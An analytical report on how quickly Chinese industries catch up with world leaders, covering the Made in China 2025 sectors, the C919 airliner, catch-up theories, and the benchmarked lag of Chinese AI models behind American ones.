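We can't learn much about how long a typical attempt takes from an average over industries that are famous for succeeding. A fairer sample would come from a list made before the results were known, such as the ten sectors that the Made in China 2025 plan named in 2015. The plan's advisers drew on 48 academics and over 400 industry experts and officials, and published more than 250 targets for those sectors.

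The second column of the table below summarises the commission's findings. The last two columns give this report's own judgements, based on figures from the commission, Rhodium and ITIF.

| Sector | Targets | World-market lead | Technical lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Missed in chips | In telecoms | In telecoms |
| Machine tools and robots | Mostly missed | No | No |
| Aircraft and space | Missed in aircraft, mostly met in space | In drones | In drones |
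| Ships | Broadly met | Yes | No |
| Rail equipment | Met for speed, missed for exports | Yes | Yes |
| Electric and efficient vehicles | Met | Yes, in electric | Yes, in electric |
| Electrical equipment | Broadly met | Yes | Yes |
| Farm machinery | Mostly missed | No | No |
| New materials | Hard to measure | In some materials | No |
| Drugs and medical devices | Met for drugs, mixed for devices | No | No |

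The commission concludes that China broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors. But the targets varied so much in difficulty that meeting them is a poor measure of catching up. China met its target for having robot companies among the world's top five by buying Kuka. Its train makers made only 16% of their sales abroad, against a target of 40%, because they were so busy with domestic orders.

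On the stricter test of a technical lead, China clearly succeeded in three of ten sectors and in part of two more. Chinese yards delivered 53% of the world's ship tonnage in 2024, but shipbuilding narrowly fails the test because South Korea still builds better gas carriers, which are among the hardest ships to make. The resulting 30% success rate is far below the 80% found by counting only the four famous industries and chips. With so few sectors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. ITIF's separate list of ten industries gives a similar result, with China level or ahead in two.

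The list is biased towards success in one respect, because the planners included industries where China had nearly succeeded already. Rhodium leaves high-speed rail out of most of its analysis for this reason, and the commission says China was on course to dominate ships and electrical equipment before the plan began. Of the remaining seven sectors, China gained a clear technical lead only in electric vehicles.

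In another respect the list is too harsh, because ten years is a short time. Several sectors that fell short have improved quickly. Chinese companies' share of the home market for robots rose from 18% in 2015 to 52% in 2024, and their share for carbon fibre rose from 12.5% to over 60% in 2023. Fewer than 5% of large pharmaceutical deals involved a Chinese company in 2020, compared with nearly 30% in 2024. Some of these sectors may well succeed by 2035, so it would be wrong to count them as failures now.

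### The C919 and its foreign engines

Commercial aircraft are the most instructive of the sectors that missed their targets. China flew a jet airliner of its own design, the Y-10, in 1980, but it never entered service. In 2008 the government founded a new company, COMAC, to compete with Boeing and Airbus. In 2015 COMAC unveiled the C919, a single-aisle jet in the same class as the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. COMAC promised a first flight in 2016 and a first delivery in 2019. The C919 first flew in 2017. China Eastern Airlines received the first one in December 2022 and began carrying passengers on it in May 2023, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026).

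Production has grown slowly since. COMAC delivered two C919s in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, according to HK01's *C919訂單破千三年半僅交付42架 紙面｢熱鬧｣產線｢慢熱｣原因為何？* (2026). By late November 2026 the total had reached 44. *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao* (Báo Mới, 2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, cites a source who expected about 15 deliveries for the year, against an original target of 28. HK01 counted about 1,150 confirmed orders in July, which would take COMAC more than seventy years to fill at 15 aircraft a year.

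The C919 flies on LEAP-1C engines from CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace of the United States and Safran of France. In May 2025, after Beijing restricted exports of rare-earth minerals, Washington suspended sales of the engines for several weeks. *China must solve its jet engine puzzle to challenge Airbus, Boeing* (Liu, 2026) reports that COMAC had planned to deliver 75 aircraft in 2025 and later cut the target to 25. It delivered 15. COMAC now has to ask the US government to approve engines one at a time, Báo Mới's source said, and a growing number of finished airframes stand outside the Shanghai factory without engines.

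Politics is only part of the reason C919 deliveries are late. Al Jazeera's *لماذا يتأخر تسليم طائرة الركاب الصينية "سي 919″؟* (2026) reports that CFM was working at full capacity and giving most of its engines to more important customers. COMAC was also short of workers in some departments, and its new assembly plant ran below capacity early in the year. Managers had hoped to build 200 aircraft a year within five to seven years but concluded this was far too optimistic.

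China has been developing the CJ-1000A, its own engine for the C919, since 2007. Li Hanming, an aviation expert quoted by Liu, said in early 2026 that certifying the engine could take up to two years and testing it on the C919 up to two more. Airlines could therefore get it in 2030 at the earliest, 23 years after work began. According to an earlier Chinese press report cited by HK01, certification was expected by the end of 2025.

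The C919 relies on foreign companies for more than its engines. Rhodium cites a 2020 count in which American companies made up almost three-fifths of its main suppliers and European companies another third. Only 14 suppliers were in China, and half of those were joint ventures with foreign companies. This had hardly changed by 2024.

Even so, the aircraft works. In the first nine months of 2026, each C919 made an average of 3.2 flights a day, against 3.7 for the A320, according to industry figures in the state-run Global Times. HK01's *C919生產開門紅* (2026) reports that European regulators began test flights in Shanghai and found the C919 safe, with some early problems to correct. They don't expect to certify it before 2028. The commission adds that the C919 has a shorter range than its rivals and burns more fuel, and that only Chinese-owned airlines had confirmed orders.

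COMAC's smaller C909 has done better. About 149 are in service, and Chinese airlines have bought no foreign regional jets since its deliveries began. Chinese-built aircraft together make up 4.7% of China's airliner fleet, up from 1.3% in 2019.

China therefore hasn't won a majority of its home market for airliners, let alone a lead. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* (2026) argues that replacing foreign parts could make the aircraft harder to sell abroad, where airlines want dependable spares and maintenance. After 18 years, COMAC's programme is very late, but it has not failed. A witness told the commission that COMAC was the only company in 80 years to have joined the small group that builds large jets.

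### Counting cases that have not finished

Averaging only the industries that caught up underestimates how long catching up takes, because it leaves out the slowest cases. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients have not yet recovered by the end of a study. They record each unfinished case as "longer than N years" and keep it in the calculation for as long as they observed it, usually with the Kaplan–Meier method.

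This report's own calculation measures the time from China's entry to a technical lead in eight industries. China took the lead in rail after 13 years, electric vehicles after 14, solar after 20 and telecoms after 36. It has not taken the lead in the other four after more than 18 years in airliners (counting from COMAC's founding), 27 in internet platforms as a whole, 43 in petrol cars (counting from the first joint venture) and 61 in chips.

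All eight industries start behind the frontier. In any year when an industry catches up, the share still behind is multiplied by the fraction of industries under observation that did not catch up that year. An industry that has not caught up by its last observed year then leaves the count without changing the share.

| Years since entry | What happens | Industries under observation | Share still behind |
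|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Rail catches up | 8 | 88% |
| 14 | Electric vehicles catch up | 7 | 75% |
| 18 | Airliners leave, unfinished | 6 | 75% |
| 20 | Solar catches up | 5 | 60% |
| 27 | Internet platforms leave, unfinished | 4 | 60% |
| 36 | Telecoms catches up | 3 | 40% |

The estimated median time to catch up is 36 years, when the share of industries still behind first drops below half. Without the unfinished industries, the median of the other four is 17 years, so including them more than doubles the estimate. The difference is larger for the world-market lead, where the median is 6 years without the unfinished industries and 30 with them.

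Neither median is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the 36-year median starts between 13 and 20 years, depending on the formula, and has no upper limit because petrol cars and chips may never catch up. The choice of industries matters just as much. The median falls to 20 years without petrol cars and internet platforms. Adding two more industries that have not caught up after forty years would mean that the share still behind never falls to half, so there would be no median.

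The eight industries were also chosen by hand, and half of them have caught up. That share is roughly in line with the three to five successes among the ten sectors of Made in China 2025, but a different mix would be defensible. The method also assumes that an industry still behind after 18 years has the same prospects that a later success, such as solar, had at that age. This is doubtful for airliners and chips, which depend on foreign parts or machines that other governments can withhold. If their prospects are worse, even 36 years is too short.

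Only two of the eight Chinese industries took the technical lead within 15 years of entry, and both are among the cases people cite most often. The record therefore gives little support for forecasting that a Chinese industry will lead that soon.

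## Why did some industries catch up faster than others?

Chinese train makers took the technical lead 13 years after entering the industry and telecoms companies after 36, while chipmakers still trail after 61. Economists who study latecomers have several explanations for such differences. Most of these explanations were based on other countries' industries, especially South Korea's, so the Chinese cases are a fairly independent test.

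### Windows of opportunity

Low wages and imitation can help a latecomer enter an industry and win customers, but they don't explain how it overtakes the leader. Lee and Malerba (2017) argue in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* that overtaking usually requires a window of opportunity, which is a change in technology, demand or public policy that weakens the incumbents' advantage.

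In steel, the window came from a new technology, an Austrian furnace that Japanese steelmakers adopted quickly while American companies kept their old methods. Japan took the lead around 1980. In regional jets, the window came from demand and rules. American airlines had agreed with their pilots' unions to limit regional jets to 50 seats, which favoured Bombardier of Canada. When the airlines and unions relaxed the limit in the 2000s, Embraer of Brazil took the lead with larger aircraft.

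When a new technology gives latecomers an opening, the incumbents' response matters as much as the opening itself. Motorola kept investing in analogue phones after digital standards had spread, and lost its lead to Nokia in 1998. But Canon and Nikon stayed ahead when cameras went digital, because digital models relied mostly on technology they already had. A new technology therefore helps latecomers mainly when the leaders' experience doesn't carry over to it.

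The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Lee and Malerba admit that it is hard to tell whether an incumbent made a mistake or a sensible choice that turned out badly. The leader also kept its position in only two of the 14 episodes they studied, so the study is weak evidence of how often latecomers miss a window.

In China, demand and policy windows were open in the slow industries as well as the fast ones. Chinese drivers bought millions of petrol cars while import tariffs were high, and the state has supported chipmaking for decades. These windows may have been necessary, but they can't explain why some industries caught up faster than others. The technology window better explains the difference, since Chinese carmakers overtook foreign rivals in electric cars after failing to do so in petrol cars.

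China took the lead in trains and solar panels without any such shift in technology. In rail, the incumbents' response was decisive. Each of the four foreign train makers sold its designs because it feared the others would sell theirs. The South Korean steelmaker POSCO was similarly lucky, equipping its second mill cheaply with the latest technology because a slump after the second oil shock had made established companies more willing to sell.

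### Following the leader or leaving its path

Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, used selected South Korean industries to work out how latecomers build up their technology. They distinguish three strategies:

- Path-following means going through the same stages as the leader, usually at lower cost.
- Stage-skipping means taking the same route but leaving out some of the stages.
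- Path-creating means using a new technology to develop in a direction the leader has not taken.

Keun Lee (2019), in *Economics of Technological Leapfrogging*, stresses that successful latecomers do not simply follow, but the Chinese record is more mixed. Chinese train and solar companies mostly followed, and made many of their own advances only as they neared the frontier. Huawei skipped a stage by never making equipment for first-generation mobile networks. Electric cars are the clearest case of Chinese companies creating a new technological path.

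The choice of strategy doesn't predict very well how fast an industry catches up, because path-following produced both the fastest success (rail) and some of the slowest industries (petrol cars and chips). It works faster when the leading companies will sell what they know than when they keep the important parts to themselves.

Path-creating has its own risks, because a company has to choose the right technology and find someone to buy the first, inferior versions. Chinese cities helped with the second problem by buying electric buses and taxis. China Mobile did the same by buying equipment for TD-SCDMA, China's own 3G standard, but the technology proved a poor choice.

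### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

Keun Lee also proposed a simpler explanation in *Schumpeterian Analysis of Economic Catch-up* (2013). He argues that latecomers do best in technologies with a short cycle time, meaning knowledge goes out of date quickly. The leaders' experience then loses its value sooner, and newcomers have less old knowledge to learn.

Keun Lee measures cycle time from patent citations, according to *Schumpeterian Analysis of Catch-up and Post-Catchup in Korean Capitalism* (2016), a SASE conference abstract. Each patent lists earlier patents it builds on. If a patent from 2020 cites patents from 2018, 2014 and 2010, the cited patents are six years old on average. The average for all patents in a field shows how much its inventors rely on older technology. Lee acknowledges that one number may seem too little to explain such a complex process, but he argues that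 cycle time reflects many other features of a technology and explains catching up better than the alternatives.

Chinese firms caught up faster in internet platforms than in petrol cars, which fits the theory. *Patterns of Catch-up in Technologies and Markets* contrasts information technology, which advances through radical changes and explicit knowledge, with carmaking, which advances gradually through experience and tacit knowledge. Rail fits less well. Train technology changes slowly, yet Chinese firms caught up fast because they could buy designs that had taken others decades to develop.

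Advanced chips are the hardest case for the theory, because a new generation of memory chips arrives every three or four years, which should make chipmaking suit latecomers. A defender of the theory could reply that the knowledge of how to make chips accumulates even as the chips themselves go out of date. Engineers who have learned to find the defects in one process start the next with an advantage. Lee and Malerba similarly argue that each generation of memory chips builds on the last and that entry is expensive. Patent citations can miss this knowledge, since much of it is tacit or secret.

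This reply is probably right, but it makes the theory less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster now has to judge both how fast a technology changes and how much of the old knowledge remains useful. Analysts are tempted to make the second judgement after seeing who won.

Accumulated knowledge also didn't stop earlier latecomers in chips. Japan passed the United States in memory in 1982, and South Korea passed Japan in 1993. Samsung, the main South Korean company, worked on two generations of chips at once and invested during slumps, when its Japanese rivals were cautious. The government gave it little help entering the industry because officials doubted it could succeed. But a 1986 trade agreement set a minimum price for memory chips in the United States, which raised Japanese profits and gave South Korean producers room to grow. China has likewise come closest to the frontier in memory,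 though foreign governments never withheld the best machines from Samsung.

### Why a leader may sensibly decline a new technology

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) showed that a country can lose its lead even if its companies make no mistakes, whereas the explanations so far often treat incumbents as complacent. The model needs only two differences between the countries: the leader has more experience with the old technology, and the follower has lower wages.

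Here is an invented example in which labour is the only cost:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $30 | $15 |
| Units per hour, old technology | 10 | 4 |
| Cost per unit, old technology | $3.00 | $3.75 |
| Units per hour, new technology at first | 6 | 6 |
| Cost per unit, new technology at first | $5.00 | $2.50 |

Switching to the new technology would raise the leader's unit cost from $3.00 to $5.00, so it keeps the old one. The follower switches, which cuts its unit cost from $3.75 to $2.50 and lets it undersell the leader. Suppose practice eventually raises output with the new technology to 20 units an hour. The follower's unit cost falls to $0.75, and would be only $1.50 even if its wages rose to the leader's level. By then the leader can't compete using the old technology, and switching would still raise its unit cost to $5.00 at first.

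A company in the leading country might foresee this and still not switch. In the model, whatever a company learns spreads to its domestic competitors, so a company that switched would bear the early losses alone but share the later gains with them.

For the follower to overtake the leader, the new technology must initially produce between 5 and 10 units an hour. If it produced fewer than 5, the follower's cost would be above $3.00, which is too high to enter the market. If it produced more than 10, the leader would switch too and probably stay ahead. A larger wage gap lowers the minimum, which makes overtaking more likely.

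Electric cars fit the model best. The first ones looked poor to companies that had spent decades improving petrol engines, but not to a battery maker such as BYD. Payment by phone is a similar case, because it looked poor to Americans who were used to credit cards.

The model doesn't explain the other successes. Kawasaki and Siemens weren't protecting an outdated kind of train, and Chinese solar companies made much the same kind of cell as their German rivals. The model is incomplete even for electric cars, because it leaves out the subsidy rules that held back Panasonic and LG in China.

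### Rhodium's three conditions

Rhodium Group studied the sectors in the Made in China 2025 plan and found that Chinese companies advanced fastest in those with one or more of three features: a need for expensive factories and equipment, a large market (often with state support), or a new industry with no established world leader.

Capital-intensive industries have an advantage in catching up because China can supply capital cheaply. Rhodium cites an estimate that state support averages 4.5% of company revenue in the Chinese sectors studied, compared with 0.69% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Banks also lend according to official priorities, so a favoured company can build a factory and lose money on it for years.

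These conditions are a weak test because an industry only has to meet "one or more" of them. Advanced chips meet two of the three, since chip factories are extremely expensive and China is a huge market for chips. Airliners meet the same two. Subsidies don't distinguish the industries that caught up from those that didn't, either. Average government grants to listed companies rose fastest in two of the plan's sectors, which together include electric vehicles and semiconductors.

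The lack of an established leader better distinguishes the industries where China caught up quickly from those where it didn't, and it is also Matthews's condition for Chinese success. Electric cars had no established leader, while petrol cars, airliners and chips did. But Chinese train makers and Huawei succeeded against established leaders, so the lack of one makes catching up easier but is not essential.

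### McKinsey's forecast and biotechnology

Theories can also be judged by the predictions people made with them. *The China Effect on Global Innovation* (2015), by the consulting firm McKinsey's Global Institute, divided about 30 industries into four kinds. It then counted the industries in which Chinese companies' share of world revenue exceeded 12%, China's share of the world economy in 2013.

| Kind of industry | How companies innovate | Industries above 12% | Chinese share of world revenue |
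|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency-driven | Cheaper and faster production | 9 of 12 | Solar panels 51% |
| Customer-focused | Products that meet buyers' needs | 3 of 7 | Household appliances 36% |
| Engineering-based | Accumulated know-how and suppliers' technology | 3 of 8 | Rail equipment 41%, cars 8%, airliners 1% |
| Science-based | Discoveries turned into products | 0 of 4 | Chip design 3%, branded drugs under 1% |

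China's weakness in science-based industries was clearest in drugs. Around 2012, Chinese researchers wrote 17% of the world's life-science papers and filed 10% of the patents, but produced only 2% of new drugs. McKinsey blamed weak patent protection, a lack of basic research and slow regulators, among other things. Permission to start human trials of a conventional drug took 13 months in China, compared with about one in the United States. New drugs also take ten to twenty years to develop, so recent spending had not had time to produce results.

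McKinsey thought China could become a world centre for life sciences, and singled out drug discovery and genetics.

Chinese drug companies have since advanced a long way. In 2025 they signed 186 deals to license drugs abroad, worth up to $137.7 billion, nearly ten times the 2021 level, according to City News Service's *China Drugmakers Climb the Value Chain as a National 'Pillar Industry'* (2026). China had over 7,000 drugs in development, more than 30% of the world total. Some foreign companies are buying rights to Chinese medicines that don't exist yet, according to The Wire China's *Pharma Bets Big on Chinese Drugmakers* (2026).

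These figures make the change look larger than it is. The 30% counts drugs in development, whereas McKinsey's 2% counted launched drugs. McKinsey estimated that about 90% of drugs fail in human trials. The deal values also include payments that depend on later success. Deals in the first half of 2026 had a potential value of about $110 billion, but City News Service's *China's Biotech Licensing Boom Has a Value Problem* (2026) puts the disclosed upfront payments at about $5 billion. Experts quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese Innovative Drugs’ Int’l Growth, Marketing Still Need Progress Despite Rising Outbound* (2026) say Chinese companies are still weak at developing and selling drugs worldwide.

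Felix Fei of the consulting firm EY said in City News Service's *A Headline Drug Deal Is Only the Tip of a More Complicated* (2026) that the United States still leads in basic research and in finding new biological targets for drugs. China's strength is turning known or emerging science into drugs ready for trials quickly and cheaply.

McKinsey got the direction right, but its division of industries into four kinds was a poor guide to how fast each would catch up. Biotechnology, which it classed as science-based, has advanced much faster than airliners, which it classed as engineering-based. McKinsey correctly expected Chinese companies to catch up in electric vehicles, but it criticised the rule that only locally made cars qualified for subsidies, arguing that this limited competition and learning. Barwick and colleagues later found that protection of this kind gave Chinese battery makers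 experience and cut their costs.

Some of the other theories explain biotechnology better. *China's annual drug licensing share hit 30% of global deals* (2026), a newsletter article by China Innovation Watch, argues that Western companies had built their organisations around traditional small-molecule drugs, whereas Chinese ones could start with newer types, such as engineered antibodies and cell therapies. Besides this technology window, there was a demand window, because the world's 25 largest drug companies could be $370 billion short of their growth targets by 2032 as their patents expire. Low wages also helped, since Chinese researchers typically earned 20–40% as much as those in rich countries when McKinsey wrote. Li's *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (2026) reports growing concern in Washington about national security, which could narrow the policy window.

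### Causes against cases

The table shows how the main proposed causes apply to the eight industries whose catch-up times the previous section compared. The entries are judgements, and several are debatable. A plus sign means China had not taken the technical lead by 2026.

| Industry | Years to technical lead | New technology weakened incumbents | Core knowledge for sale or hire | No established leader | Large demand | Strong state support |
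|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail | 13 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electric vehicles | 14 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solar panels | 20 | No | Yes | No | Yes, abroad | Mostly late |
| Telecoms equipment | 36 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Internet platforms | 27+ | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Airliners | 18+ | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Petrol cars | 43+ | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
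| Advanced chips | 61+ | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

All eight industries had large demand, so we can't tell from them what would have happened without it. State support was strong in both the fastest and the slowest industries. It may have been necessary in some of them, but it doesn't explain why some caught up faster than others.

A new technology and access to knowledge look more important. Rail and solar companies could buy or hire the core knowledge, electric carmakers benefited from a new technology, and telecoms companies had some of both. Makers of airliners, petrol cars and chips had only partial access to knowledge and no helpful shift in technology. But such patterns are easy to find once the results are known. Five causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and eight industries can cover at most eight of them.

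Comparisons within one industry are more reliable because more of the background stays the same. Chinese companies took the lead in solar cells, whose production lines anyone could buy, while they were still weak in purified silicon, whose makers kept their methods secret. This is the best evidence that access to knowledge affects how fast a country catches up. The best evidence that a new technology also affects this is the contrast between petrol and electric cars.

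Even that contrast doesn't isolate a single cause. Electric cars were both a new technology and a field without an established leader, and no other industry in the table clearly had one without the other. Private companies also replaced state-owned ones as the leading Chinese carmakers, though state ownership can't be the whole problem, since state-owned companies built the trains.

Airliners and chips are very complex, require tacit knowledge, and face foreign restrictions on essential parts or machines. Petrol cars show that a latecomer can trail for decades even without such restrictions. None of the eight industries faced strict foreign controls on a technology that was otherwise easy to master, so the table can't show how much the controls alone slow a country down.

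## How far behind the US frontier is Chinese AI?

The best Chinese AI models perform about as well as the best American ones did six to nine months earlier. In large language models, China has reached two of the four milestones. It entered the field in 2021, the year after OpenAI published GPT-3. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) traces the Chinese company Z.ai's models back to one that a Tsinghua University group released in March 2021. Chinese companies have probably held most of their home market since 2023, when they began offering chatbots to the public. China has not reached the other two milestones, which are leading the world market by revenue and taking the technical lead.

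### Chinese models and open-weight models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index and uses it to compare the best Chinese and American models. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure doesn't measure China's lag. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI has published some too, and Alibaba kept the parameters of its Qwen3-Max private. The seven-month average for China's lag also covers a different period, which includes 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese labs were probably furthest behind.

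Both figures rely on release dates, which may understate how far behind the Chinese labs are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, though this is a personal estimate.

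### Why months and points can disagree

A gap in months depends on how fast the leader has been improving as well as on how much better its model is. If the leader improves steadily,

months behind = 12 × (points behind) ÷ (points the leader gains per year)

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have gained 6 points a year. When the frontier speeds up, a Chinese lab can fall further behind in points while its lag in months shrinks. For example, a lab that is 6 points behind a frontier gaining 6 points a year is 12 months behind. If the gap later grows to 8 points but the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, the lag is about seven months.

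The lag in months can also grow while the gap in points shrinks, if the top score stays the same. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no later model has led for even a third as long. During that year, a Chinese lab could gain points every month and still fall another month behind, until it matched GPT-4. This almost certainly explains the maximum lag of 14 months.

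The frontier also moves in jumps, so a lab can match a four-month-old model just after its competitors have made a large advance. The average open-weight gap since January has been 8 points, which at 14 points a year is seven months of progress, not four. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) therefore separates the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to match the leader's current best. The forward-looking gap can't be measured until the follower has matched that model.

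### Tests by the American and British governments

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

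chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The gap varied greatly between tests. V4 Pro came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all five tests of mathematics and natural science. It was much further behind on two tests with questions that CAISI describes as held out from the public, scoring 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% in software engineering and 46% against 79% in abstract reasoning. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old. Chinese labs may have tuned their models to the public tests, but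 those tests are also easier, which leaves the better model less room to score higher.

CAISI is not neutral, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a smaller gap in hacking. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute puts the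 lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It warns that the result covers only cyber skills, and it treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

UK AISI also cautioned that Chinese labs might not repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The first test of that caution came in July with Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The models were also tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models developed an attack that took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had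 switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers couldn't use them this way. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

### Where the 3% came from

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported that the gap had fallen to about 3%, the lowest on record. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, took the figure from LiveBench, a public set of tests. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of Anthropic's score.

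The 3% gap therefore compares two models on one set of tests and does not measure how far behind China is in time. Because both models scored high, the gap looks larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world, and Lea himself said the narrower gap did not mean that Chinese companies would pass the American leaders.

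The following month, an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave a much larger gap. It also combines several tests into one score. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, or 28% less. Both companies had released newer models by then, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between the two gaps. The size of a percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the tests are.

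The 2.7% American lead in Stanford's annual survey is even harder to interpret. It comes from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. The Next Web (2026) gives the ratings in March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a ByteDance model. On this kind of scale, a 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing either model. The survey's gaps for May 2023, between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, come from other tests, so comparing them with the 2.7% exaggerates how far China has caught up.

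### The trend since 2023

Chinese labs closed much of the gap between early 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored higher on Epoch's index than o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. The direction since then depends on the measure:

| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight against closed models (Epoch AI) | 3 months, 7 points | 4 months, 8 points (2026) | Slightly wider |
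| Cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) | Narrower |
| LiveBench (Mint) | 9% (May 2026) | 3% (September 2026) | Narrower |

Some of this movement comes from when the lag was measured. The lag grows by a month every month until a strong Chinese model appears, then drops at once. In late July 2025, an Alibaba model scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, about 2 points below xAI's Grok 4. Chinese models released that autumn scored about the same, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November, so the gap grew to almost 9 points. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, after several American releases.

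The lag has therefore shown no clear trend since early 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures do show rapid narrowing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the June figure, which is halfway between those for May and September. But Epoch's index covers more tests and a longer period, and in November Ahmed saw signs that the gap was widening to as much as nine months.

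To keep the lag steady, Chinese labs still have to improve as fast as American ones, with far less computing power. They do this partly through their own work, such as DeepSeek's methods for getting more out of fewer chips. They also use distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), though *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that this is far from the main source of their progress.

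### Home market, use abroad and revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so Chinese companies' majority share of the home market is weak evidence of how competitive they are. Some Chinese developers still want the American models. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Anthropic's Claude through proxies abroad.

Use abroad is better evidence of how far behind Chinese AI is. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers. The start-up Polsia cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a model from MiniMax of Shanghai. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

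DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in the month to early October. It processed about 85 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure usage. But OpenRouter doesn't count customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and tokens are a poor guide to revenue. When Businessweek had seven models build the same online coffee shop, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. At those prices, Moonshot would have to sell about four such jobs to bring in as much revenue as Anthropic does from one. It may earn nothing from companies that download its models and run them on their own.

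American AI companies are far ahead in revenue. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users. Lea thinks the Chinese industry may not make a profit until 2030, because over 1,100 language models are competing on price.

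### Earlier forecasts

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up in AI by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He was summarising the timetable in the AI plan that the Chinese government had published that July.

Schmidt's first two dates have passed, and he was wrong about both for language models. GPT-3 had no Chinese equivalent in 2020, and American models still led Epoch's index at the end of 2025. He would have a better case in facial recognition, which was a larger part of AI when he spoke. Beijing may also judge its plan differently, since its main goal, as Chan told a congressional committee, is to spread AI through the economy.

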